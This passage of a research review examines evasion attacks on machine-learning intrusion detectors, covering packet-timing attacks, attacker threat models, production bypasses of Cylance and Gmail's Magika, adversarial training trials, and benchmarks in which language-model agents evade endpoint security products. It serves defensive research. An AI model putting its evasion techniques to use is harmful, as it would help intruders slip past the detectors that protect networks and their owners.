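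*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* tested an attacker who changes only the departure times of packets. Many industrial detectors divide time into short windows and compute features for each, so moving a packet slightly can put it in a different window. The attacker never queried the detector and could shift packets by no more than the flow's natural variation in timing, up to a set maximum. The table shows attack success rates for some of the 14 kinds of traffic, with a maximum shift of one second.

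| Dataset and traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, password guessing | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| DataSense, password guessing | 29% | 65% | 27% |
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |

The same kind of attack gave almost opposite results in the two datasets. The denial-of-service traffic in DataSense consists of slow connections that tie up a server rather than a flood, so a small shift can move a large part of a window's packets. Some averages are also unstable; for example, the 65% for password guessing has a standard deviation of 40 points across five runs.

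The highest rates are partly due to how the experiment counts success. If the attack moves every packet out of a window, the detector has nothing to classify there, and the experiment counts the window as evaded. But the packets are now in a neighbouring window, which may still raise an alert. An operator would want to know whether the whole attack went undetected.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* also checked whether the packet count, duration and gaps between packets in each window were arithmetically consistent. For two comparison attacks that edited features directly, about 44% to 67% of windows failed. For the timing attack, 3% to 15% failed on backdoor traffic, but on some DataSense traffic it did no better than the comparison attacks. The timing attack's features came from actual packet times, so they could not be impossible. Its failures must therefore be errors in the check, probably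 in windows with very few packets, and the figures for the comparison attacks may contain similar errors.

The experiment changed the timestamps in recorded traffic but did not resend the packets. In a live exchange, delaying a request also delays the reply and whatever the attacker sends next, which a recording cannot show. Larger shifts were also easier to notice. At the smallest limit on the shift, 84% of the altered backdoor flows passed a set of four timing checks, but only 34% passed at the largest limit.

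An earlier timing attack called TANTRA averaged a 99.99% evasion rate across eight attacks, according to the review in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*. TANTRA learned the timing of benign traffic from the target network and could change an attack's timing without limit. Its higher success came with these advantages and was measured on different detectors, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

The same review describes two studies from 2020 in which attackers altered sensor readings. Erba and colleagues ran their attack in real time on an industrial test system. They found that replaying old readings worked poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the features that the detector monitored. Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks on a water-treatment system by altering an average of about three of its 12 sensors. In both studies, the attacker could already change what the plant's own devices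 reported. Someone who can only send packets to a network from outside has far less control.

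## What is known about attackers and deployed detectors

The laboratory attacks on real traffic show what an attacker could do with enough knowledge of the detector. Researchers disagree about whether anyone outside a laboratory attacks detectors this way. Skeptics point to industrial data and to how little attackers can learn about a detector. Researchers who think such attacks do happen rely mainly on tests of commercial products, few of which inspect network traffic.

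### Phishing pages, spam and a contest

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradient computations. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy still relied on this work when they wrote that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

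Apruzzese and colleagues then examined three industrial cases. For one, a security company gave them data from its deployed detector of phishing websites, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, some 9,000 samples fell so close to the detector's decision boundary that experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks known for decades and no sign that attackers had used gradients.

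That sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it can miss successful attacks. An attack that pushes the score far past the threshold, as projected gradient descent does, would get the page classified as harmless with high confidence, and no expert would see it. An attack that stops just past the threshold, as DeepFool does, would be more likely to reach the experts' queue.

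The second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale activity, including the repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also combines the results of several layers and delays its response, so spammers may not know what led to their detection.

The third was a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of the field. Researchers usually measure the effort behind a black-box attack in queries, which leaves out the attackers' working time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences, and only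 three gave any cost in dollars.

None of the three cases involved network intrusion, but they show that attackers can evade learned detectors with little effort and without gradients. This makes it less likely that attackers would use gradients elsewhere.

### What an attacker must know and control

Network detectors are harder to study from outside than phishing or spam filters. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network and wants to spread undetected. They judged how easily this attacker could gain power over five elements of the detector.

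| Element | What the attacker would gain | How realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to build a similar detector, or to poison the real one | Unlikely, because the operator or vendor keeps the data on protected machines |
| Feature set | Knowledge of which properties of the traffic matter | Partial knowledge is realistic, full knowledge is not |
| Detection model | The parameters, and so the gradients | Unlikely without breaking into the detector itself |
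| Feedback | The detector's verdict on test traffic | Difficult, and usually limited to a few uncertain observations |
| Depth of manipulation | The ability to change packets, or the feature vector directly | Changing packets is realistic, but changing the vector requires control of the detector |

Attackers have difficulty getting feedback because a detector sends its alerts to the administrators. If the network automatically blocks whatever the detector flags, an attacker could learn something from which connections fail. Breaking into the administrators' console would also provide feedback, but someone with that much access would have little need for an evasion attack. An attacker could also buy the same commercial product and query it privately without limit, but would have to find out which product the target uses and imitate the target's network.

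Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, and has neither feedback nor training data. This attacker could still compute gradients on a substitute model, but would have to train it on data from another source.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) found similar limits in other uses of machine learning. Of the 271 practitioners surveyed, only 4.1% reported that outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

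In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries to their models, about as many set no limit, and only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Yet most of the black-box evasion papers they compared described attacks that needed 100 to 1,000 queries. They suggest that limited access may partly explain why so few incidents are known. Their figures cover all kinds of models, and only 13.7% of the respondents' companies were in cybersecurity, so the shares for intrusion detectors could be quite different.

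### Three routes that might work

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed attacks published since 2022 and organised their requirements as an attack tree. Such a diagram starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the conditions for reaching it.

One branch of the tree covers changes to the feature vector, which outsiders cannot access. The other covers changes to packets, which require the attacker to keep the connection valid and the attack working, handle side effects on other features, and know enough about the detector to choose useful changes. elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that most of these conditions would hold. They also point out that an attacker who could query the detector freely would not need gradients, because it would be simpler to try changes until one worked.

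They found three routes partly feasible, each with a drawback. The simplest is to change packets blindly, for instance by padding them with random bytes. This requires no knowledge of the model, but it can backfire, as blind padding did in the traffic experiments.

The second route is to infer the detector's reactions from side channels. An attack that Ennaji and colleagues published in 2025 uses response times, processor load and dropped packets. These signals also change with network load and hardware, and collecting them takes long enough to increase the risk of discovery. A passive detector, which only copies packets, would not delay or drop traffic, so an outsider would have even less to observe.

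The third option is to train a substitute model, as the *Adv-Bot* study did. elShehaby and Matrawy object that the study gives the attacker half of the target's training data. Longari and colleagues' car experiments suggest that similar data would work almost as well, but the attacker would still have to find it. The substitute can also become outdated when the operator retrains the detector, an effect that elShehaby and Matrawy tested separately.

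The tree is a useful list of obstacles, but its ratings are judgements, and nobody has measured how hard each obstacle is to overcome. elShehaby and Matrawy themselves write that the three routes could still be "lethal" to a detector.

### Managing the risk without a robust model

Even if evasion is possible, a robust model may not be the best protection. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compared the costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are adversarial, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every error costs the same and every adversarial input fools the ordinary model, the robust model is worthwhile only when

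z < p × A.

If a non-robust model is 95% accurate and one input in 100 is adversarial, a robust model would need an accuracy above 94.05% to do better. This comparison leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing for the robust model.

The condition is much stricter in intrusion detection because attacks are rare. Suppose that all 100 attacks in the earlier example of a million flows are adversarial, and that the ordinary model is 99% accurate. The robust model could lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, or 99 additional errors.

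The result changes completely if a missed attack costs c times as much as a false alarm. The condition becomes

z < (c × p × A) / (1 − p + c × p),

and with c = 1,000 the robust model could lose 9 percentage points. That would mean about 90,000 more false alarms per million flows, far more than any team could investigate. The decision therefore depends at least as much on the cost of a missed attack and the analysts' capacity as on how often attackers try to evade the model.

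Raff and colleagues recommend starting with simpler measures, such as restricting who can obtain predictions, adding handwritten rules and retraining regularly. They also advise operators to check a random sample of predictions carefully, which gives a statistical upper bound on how common attacks are.

Random checks are less useful for network traffic. If analysts examined 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged flows and found no attacks, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged flows were malicious. But in the example, only 1 in 10,000 of all flows is malicious, so the detector could still have missed every attack. The check would also take 1,000 hours at two minutes per flow.

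Raff and colleagues rate evasion as realistic for attackers with partial or no knowledge of the model. They consider robust models necessary in some cases, such as when attackers may already have stolen the model or its data. Another case is when the vendor ships the model to customers, because an attacker can then reverse-engineer the product.

### Tests on production systems

The antivirus product Cylance combined a learned detector with a list of trusted content meant to prevent false alarms. Researchers reverse-engineered the list and found that Cylance labeled malicious files containing strings from it as benign. They disclosed the weakness to the vendor, and it isn't clear that criminals ever used it. Raff and colleagues compare such strings to the innocent words that spammers once added to their messages. They report that robust learning was part of the vendor's repair, and see few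 other ways to fix such a fault.

The bypass needed no gradients. It exploited a feature the vendor had added to reduce false alarms, much as an attacker could exploit the exclusions operators write for detection rules.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) relied more on gradients when they attacked Gmail's attachment scanner, with Google's permission, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail first checks attachments for known malware. Magika, a neural network, and older tools then identify each file's type so that Gmail can send it to a specialised scanner. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, the PDF goes to the wrong scanner.

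Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could get white-box access. The researchers changed only bytes that did not affect how the file worked, and used gradients to choose among them. Across seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika at least 90% of the time.

The 90% figure applies to Magika alone. To test Gmail as a whole, the researchers sent one malicious PDF to an account they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. They had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise, removed its extension and disguised it from the older file-type tools as well as Magika. A recipient's computer might not open a file without an extension, although a PDF viewer on one version of Linux did.

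Retraining Magika from a different random start reduced the success rate of a ten-byte attack from 90% to 35%, but an attacker who trained several substitute models could regain most of the lost success rate. Google has since deployed a version in Gmail that scrambles the input with a secret key before classifying it. Against this version, even an attacker with extensive computing resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

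The attack on Magika by Nasr and colleagues is good evidence that a gradient attack can be the practical choice. They argue that misleading Magika was easier than fooling the specialised scanner behind it. But their attacker had the exact model, could edit its input directly, and could see whether the message arrived. An attacker facing a network detector would rarely have any of these advantages.

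Attacks without such access can do worse in production than in the laboratory. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less effective against these services. The paper attributes the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

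Worst-case tests may still be valuable even if no attacker computes a gradient, because simpler methods can exploit the faults these tests uncover. Even the defended version of Magika sometimes failed when the researchers changed many bytes at random. On UNSW-NB15, Flood and colleagues edited the TTL and protocol without any knowledge of the model, and these edits worked better than a gradient attack. A gradient test finds such weaknesses quickly. An attacker using simpler methods may need many attempts but has no reason to keep the changes small.

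The argument holds only for changes an attacker can make. In Grini and colleagues' experiment, gradient attacks produced many examples that could not exist as network traffic, and hardening a detector against those would be wasted effort. The Gmail test avoided this problem by changing only bytes that could be altered without breaking the file.

### AI agents and the cost of evasion

If attackers avoid gradients mainly because simpler methods take less effort, easier access to expertise could change their choice. According to a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote on their poster, the optimisation behind an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious common features. AI agents, which can write and test software with little supervision, could do much of that engineering.

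The clearest evidence comes from endpoint security products, which watch the programs running on a computer. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) describes an agent system that evaded seven endpoint targets in 13% to 90% of attempts, depending on the target and the malicious program. Even a 13% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry easily without being noticed.

*BypassGym* (November 2026) is a benchmark that tests five language models against six endpoint products. It also measures the time and computing each model uses, which most earlier research on evasion left out. To confirm that the malicious programs work, the researchers first run them on a computer without a security product. The benchmark also tests whether feedback from the security product helps an agent improve its next attempt. The result matters for network detectors too, because they seldom give an attacker such feedback.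 The five models do not include the strongest available in late 2026, so the benchmark may underestimate what agents can do.

Neither experiment measured evasion of a learned network detector, but they weaken the argument that evasion takes too many resources. Buying a commercial detector, building a realistic test network and training a substitute model used to require a skilled and determined team, and agents could take over much of that work. The experiments do less to weaken the argument that attackers lack access, since an agent attacking an unfamiliar network would still not have the detector's verdicts or training data.

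### Why few evasions would come to light

A successful evasion triggers no alert, so someone has to discover the attack another way. In email, the recipient can. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. Every message had passed all the security layers, and the companies learned of them only because recipients were suspicious. Nobody reads network flows the way recipients read email, and an intruder who copies files may leave nothing for a user to notice.

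A successful evasion reaches the public record only if the victim discovers the attack and investigators still have the traffic, recognise that someone altered it to mislead the detector, and publish what they found. Suppose, for illustration, that victims discover half of these attacks, a fifth of those victims still have the traffic, a tenth of those recognise the evasion, and a tenth of those publish it. One attack in 1,000 would then reach the public record, and even after 1,000 successful evasions there would be a 37% chance of finding no report.

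It is especially hard to tell which method an attacker used. The slowed password-guessing program, for example, would send the same packets whether the attacker had computed a gradient, tried several speeds or guessed that slower would be safer. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported evasion attacks in the wild, but such reports do not establish whether any of the attackers used gradients.

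Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the search for proof as a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to provide. They call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples. The lack of recorded cases is reasonable evidence against frequent, clumsy attacks, which would leave traces elsewhere, but much weaker evidence against rare attacks by careful intruders.

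### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Operators could begin with intrusions the detector missed but they discovered by other means, such as a ransom note or an infected computer's logs. If they had kept the packets, the detector's scores and the model version in use, they could work out why the detector raised no alert. Traffic unlike anything in the training data would suggest an ordinary failure, while traffic that matched a known attack tool except in the few features the detector relied on would suggest deliberate evasion.

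If attackers were adjusting their traffic to a particular detector, the scores of missed attacks might also cluster just below the alert threshold, and the cluster might move when the operator changed the threshold. Attacks that aimed for the lowest possible score would not form this cluster, so the lack of one would not rule out evasion. A single company would probably have too few confirmed intrusions for this analysis, so vendors would need to pool data from many customers.

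To find out whether gradients give attackers an advantage, researchers would need a controlled exercise with red teams, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission. Each team would have the same goal and budget and face a production detector set to a false-alarm rate its analysts could handle. Some teams would rely on expertise alone, some on trial and error, and others on gradients from a substitute model. Teams could try each method with and without AI agents. The organisers would record the hours and money spent, whether the attack achieved its goal, and whether any alert led the defenders to discover it.

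If the gradient teams did no better than the other teams on the same budget, operators could reasonably prioritise simpler attacks. If the gradient teams found evasions that the others had missed, the organisers could ask the other teams to reproduce them by hand, using only what an outsider would know. Success would show that ordinary attackers could use the faults found in the gradient tests.

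## Experiments with adversarial training

Engineers can use the evasions that an attack finds as training material. In adversarial training, they alter the training flows with an attack algorithm, keep the correct labels, and train the detector on the altered versions. The aim is to minimise the worst-case loss introduced earlier, and researchers call this the min-max objective:

minimise over θ: Σ max over allowed δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)

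The training program repeatedly searches for the change δ that most raises the loss on a flow, then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed flow.

### One training step

The linear detector f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.3 and the malicious flow (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) illustrate a single step with a budget of 0.2 per feature.

1. The fast gradient sign method changes the flow to (0.4, 0.6, 0.3). The score falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the loss rises from 0.201 to 0.474.
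2. The program computes how the loss on the altered flow depends on the parameters. The slopes are −0.15, −0.23 and −0.11 for the three weights, and −0.38 for the constant.
3. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (2.015, −0.977, 2.011) and the constant −0.262. The worst-case loss on this flow is now 0.452.

An ordinary training step, which uses the unaltered flow, would reduce the worst-case loss only to 0.463. The two steps differ most in the second weight, which the adversarial step moves three times as far towards zero. An attacker lowers the score by raising the second feature, so the detector learns to rely less on that feature. Benign flows can go through training unaltered.

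For a neural network, the program usually replaces the single sign step with several PGD steps, each of which needs another gradient. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) report in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training takes on average 8 to 10 times as much computing as ordinary training. They also describe two variants that need less computing. Adversarial retraining, which also works for decision trees, generates the altered examples once, adds them to the original data and trains again. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary training and adds a few passes over altered examples.

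The sign step finds the worst-case change for a linear detector, but not necessarily for a neural network. Adversarial training of a neural network minimises the loss only at the points its attack reaches, within the set of changes the engineers allowed. It therefore replaces one proxy for the operator's goal with another. Even if the attack always found the worst change, there would still be the gap between loss and errors that the theory of robust surrogate losses describes.

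### DeepFool's fine-tuning experiment

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how much the choice of attack matters in adversarial training. They took four trained image classifiers and trained each for five more epochs, or passes over the training images, using only altered images. One set came from DeepFool and another from the fast gradient sign method. They then used DeepFool to measure how large a change was needed to fool each classifier.

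Fine-tuning on DeepFool's examples increased that distance by about 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for Network in Network, one of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Fine-tuning on the sign method's examples could reduce it. The two methods also had opposite effects on the error rate for unaltered images.

| Network and images | Original error | After DeepFool examples | After sign-method examples |
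|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the sign method's changes were too large. To check, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's changes before fine-tuning, and the resulting network was less robust. A large enough change can make a handwritten 1 look like a 7, and training on that image with its original label teaches the network to call it a 1. Similarly, if an attack changes a malicious flow so much that it matches ordinary traffic, training an intrusion detector on it with the label "malicious" teaches the detector to flag benign flows.

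The experiment is therefore better evidence about the size of the changes than about the two algorithms. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that training with the sign method reduced the error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged this result and pointed out that Goodfellow's team had trained on a loss that mixed original and altered images, while their own fine-tuning used altered images alone. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team also used DeepFool both to harden the networks and to measure the gain, which favours DeepFool.

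### How a weak attack overstates robustness

Weak attacks can be misleading in testing as well as in training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues again fine-tuned Network in Network on sign-method examples, this time with a much lower learning rate, and measured its robustness with both the sign method and DeepFool. The sign method exaggerated the improvement. It also missed a loss of robustness after the first epoch, which DeepFool detected.

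The packet-size detector from the section on attack algorithms shows how this can happen. The sign method overshot the normal range and left the loss at 0.20, while the worst case within the same budget has a loss of 0.97. Training with this attack would not reveal the weakness. Worse, a flexible network can reduce its training loss by curving its score so that the single step overshoots, while leaving open the region where attacks evade detection.

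In what researchers call gradient masking, evasions still exist, but the gradient no longer leads an attack to them. Defensive distillation masked gradients by making them vanish. One sign of masking is that an attacker with less knowledge of the model does better than one with more. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) cites work in which adversarially trained models resisted white-box attacks but remained vulnerable to black-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have missed existing evasions.

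Researchers can also check an attack by giving it a very large budget. With no limit on the change, an attacker could copy a benign flow exactly, so an attack that still fails is itself faulty. On some image datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not fool the classifier on every image with the sign method, however large they made ε.

These checks find only known kinds of failure. An attacker who learns about a defence can redesign the attack around it, so a tester has to do the same, a practice called adaptive evaluation. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) hardened a detector of malicious PDF files and attacked it with an algorithm that evolves files by trial and error. The algorithm needed up to 21 times as many changes to evade the hardened detector as to evade the detectors they compared it with. After they adapted the algorithm to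 the defence, it needed at most 3.7 times as many.

### Trials on network detectors

In 2020, Abou Khamis and Matrawy adversarially trained 30 intrusion detectors, one for each combination of five attacks, three neural network designs and two datasets. They tested each detector on new examples from the attack it had trained on. Accuracy improved considerably in most cases, but less for some detectors trained on DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner examples. They left for later work the question of whether a detector trained on one attack would resist the other four.

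Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, varied the mix of altered and unaltered examples used in training. Their neural network's accuracy on NSL-KDD fell from 99.61% to 14.13% under the fast gradient sign method and to 8.85% under projected gradient descent (PGD). Training on PGD examples improved accuracy under attack, and larger changes to those examples improved it more, up to a point. Raising the share of altered examples from 30% to 90% made no consistent difference. Adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered traffic.

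The 8.85% accuracy under the PGD attack is a poor measure of evasion. Benign flows made up 53% of the test set, so a detector that missed every attack and raised no false alarms would have scored 53%. The PGD attack must have altered benign flows too and turned at least 83% of them into false alarms. Some of the improvement from adversarial training may therefore have come from preventing false alarms rather than preventing evasion.

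Two trials showed little or no loss of accuracy. The detector in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reached 95.3% on unaltered traffic and 94.5% on sign-method examples. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) tested detectors for in-vehicle networks against the sign method, the basic iterative method and DeepFool. The best detector, trained on sign-method examples, was 99.47% accurate on unaltered data. To save computation, the researchers decided when to stop training by checking accuracy against the sign method, the weakest of the three attacks.

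Adversarial training can also greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered traffic. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) describes retraining several detectors on packets altered to manipulate the false-alarm rate. Most lost a little accuracy, but one fell to about 52% when 5% of the samples were adversarial. The paper suggests that its 18 features were too few.

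The widest comparison is by Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, who used 6.3 million flows, eight attacks and fifteen kinds of model. Alatawi computed all the adversarial examples on one neural network and transferred them to the other models. The hardened models learned three labels: normal, attack and adversarial. On average, 56% of the altered attacks evaded the undefended models and 25% evaded the adversarially trained ones. An ensemble of adversarially trained LightGBM models, which combine many decision trees, let through only 3%. (The paper's abstract gives the undefended average as 41%, but the detection rates in its tables fit 56%.)

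The averages hide large differences between attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary ensembles | Adversarially trained models | Adversarially trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| PGD | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries | – | 44% | 27% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated evasion by the first two attacks, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded far more often against the adversarially trained models than against ordinary ensembles.

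The drop from 56% to 3% also overstates the defence's effect. The ensemble is made of LightGBM models, so the fairer baseline is undefended LightGBM, which was already the most resistant of the undefended models. Its detection rates imply that about 25% of the altered attacks evaded it.

All eight attacks appeared in both training and testing, and Alatawi computed the examples once, on an undefended network, so the hardened detectors never faced an attacker who had adapted to them. A second model identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had produced an example, and it was almost perfect on four of them, including PGD and DeepFool. The attack software evidently leaves recognisable traces in the features, and detectors with an "adversarial" label may have learned those traces as a shortcut. An attacker who used different software, or simply slowed down a password-guessing program,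 might not leave them.

Resistance to altered attacks may not help a detector catch new kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* found a gap between the two on CICIDS2017. The gap recurred on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where a convolutional network caught at least 96% of altered known attacks but only 29% of flows from unseen families. Zaro did not use adversarial training, so the experiment did not test its effect on detecting unseen families.

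### Feature-space examples and realisable ones

Training on altered feature vectors takes little compute, but the vectors may not correspond to anything an attacker can send. Suppose an attacker trying to evade the linear detector can only raise the second feature, by padding packets. Training against changes of up to 0.2 in all three features guards against reductions in the first and third, which this attacker can't make, but doesn't account for an increase of 1.5 in the second.

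Dyrmishi and colleagues tested adversarial training in three fields. They trained models on adversarial examples that took little compute to generate but ignored the field's constraints, then attacked the models with a method that obeyed those constraints. In botnet detection, training on examples made with projected gradient descent (PGD) protected the detector effectively against realistic changes to its features. Unrealistic examples helped less in text classification, and they brought little or no benefit in Windows malware detection, even when the researchers generated many more of them.

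Two measurements help explain the difference: whether the low-compute and realistic attacks move an input in similar directions, and how far each attack moves it relative to the distance to the nearest example of the class the attacker wants. In the botnet data, the two attacks were similar on both measurements. In the malware data, the low-compute attack moved files much less far than the realistic attack did, and in different directions.

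Realistic examples would solve this problem, but they can be very slow to produce. For malware, a PGD example took 0.002 seconds and a working altered program took 45 seconds. At those rates, 10,000 PGD examples would take 20 seconds, while 10,000 working programs would take more than five days. For botnet traffic, a PGD example took 0.12 seconds and a realistic one took 0.95 seconds. However, the realistic botnet attack changed features under constraints and did not send packets, so its success as a test is weak evidence about side effects on a live network.

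Zaro's experiment is consistent with the botnet result. Most of the altered flows had inconsistent features, so Zaro repeated the attacks and corrected the dependent features after every step. For budgets up to 0.2, the lowest detection rate rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the convolutional network and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the transformer. The inconsistent features had therefore had little effect on the strength of the attacks.

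Malware researchers have looked for ways to keep adversarial training examples closer to real inputs. *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings* (2021) compares training on changes to a network's internal representation of its input with training on altered text strings. Among classifiers with similar accuracy on unaltered files, those trained on altered strings were generally more robust, although both kinds lost some accuracy. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for generating the examples by modifying the programs themselves.

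### REPLICANT

The most detailed test of that approach is *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026). REPLICANT is a reinforcement-learning system that learns by trial and error which changes help Android malware pass as harmless. Each change adds code from a benign app, so the malicious code stays intact. The researchers calculated each change's effect on the detector's features in advance, so they could train without rebuilding an app at every step.

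Researchers ran 15 rounds of adversarial training to harden a detector. In each round, a new attacker with access to the detector's scores learned to evade it, and the researchers added every successful variant to the training data and retrained the detector. They doubled the attacker's training every five rounds because evasions became harder to find.

They compared this with hardening on APG, the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues introduced, which always adds whatever code lowers the score most. The table gives average attack success rates against seven hardened detectors.

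| Attack used for hardening | REPLICANT succeeds | APG succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, detectors hardened with REPLICANT resisted APG, an attack they had not trained on, better than detectors hardened with APG itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety, because APG reuses the same few pieces of code, whereas REPLICANT tries many combinations while it is still learning. But APG still evaded one of the detectors hardened with REPLICANT 51% of the time.

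A further experiment tested an attacker with more options than the defender had allowed for. The researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the available code pieces. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time with the same half and 91.3% of the time with the full set. Almost all the protection depended on the defender guessing the attacker's options correctly. For a network detector, the equivalent would be training against delayed packets and then facing an attacker who also pads them.

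Routine updates can also erode the protection. When the researchers updated the hardened detectors every month with newly labelled apps, the success rate of an attacker trained in advance rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered apps. The 0.1% and 0.6% rates are for an attacker that did not adapt. In the main test, which covered a different period, attackers with access to the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time.

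### Robustness, accuracy and false alarms

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a detector must lose to become robust. Some loss is unavoidable when an attacker can make malicious flows look like benign ones. If every attacker in the million-flow example sends the altered flow (0.4, 0.6, 0.3), and one benign flow in 1,000 has the same features, flagging those values catches all 100 attacks but raises about 1,000 false alarms. That is ten times what an operator with a limit of 0.01% can accept. No training method can separate these attacks from the matching benign flows without another feature.

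Raj and colleagues argue that a detector's accuracy on unaltered traffic generally conflicts with its robustness. They report an inverse relationship between the two and warn that choosing detectors by accuracy is misleading. Other comparisons do not support this as a general rule. In Zaro's tests, the two tree-based models were the best on both measures. In Alatawi's, the model with the lowest balanced accuracy on unaltered traffic also lost the most under attack. All three studies compare different detector designs, so none isolates the effect of adversarial training.

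Trials that isolate the effect of adversarial training mostly report small losses of accuracy or F1, and DeepFool fine-tuning brought a small gain. Even a small loss can mean many more false alarms. Hardening with REPLICANT reduced the detectors' average F1 in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%, but raised their average over three years from 26.7% to 29.5% as the apps changed. About 10% of the apps were malware, so if precision and the detection rate both started at 80.4%, the false-alarm rate started at 2.2%. It would have risen to 3.8% if the whole first-month loss came from false alarms, and would not have risen if the whole loss came from missed malware.

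A detector may also look robust just because it raises more alerts. Alatawi's figures imply that the undefended LightGBM model flagged about 6% of benign flows and missed 25% of altered attacks, while the random forest flagged less than 1% and missed about 71%. The two might rank differently at the same false-alarm rate. Alatawi reports a balanced accuracy and an F1 of 0.98 for the hardened ensemble. A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate could reach those scores, yet it would raise 20,000 false alarms per million benign flows.

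Malware detection provides the clearest warnings about adversarial training. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier attempts that raised the false-alarm rate to as much as 85% for PDF files and 67% for Android apps. Their own method kept it at 0.56%, with an accuracy of 99.74%. It calculates an upper bound on the loss over all allowed changes instead of running an attack, so the result does not depend on how well an attack searches those changes. They also kept the set of allowed changes small, for example by letting the attacker insert content under only one branch of the file's structure. They could prove that no allowed change would evade detection for 92% of the malicious files, on average over three such sets.

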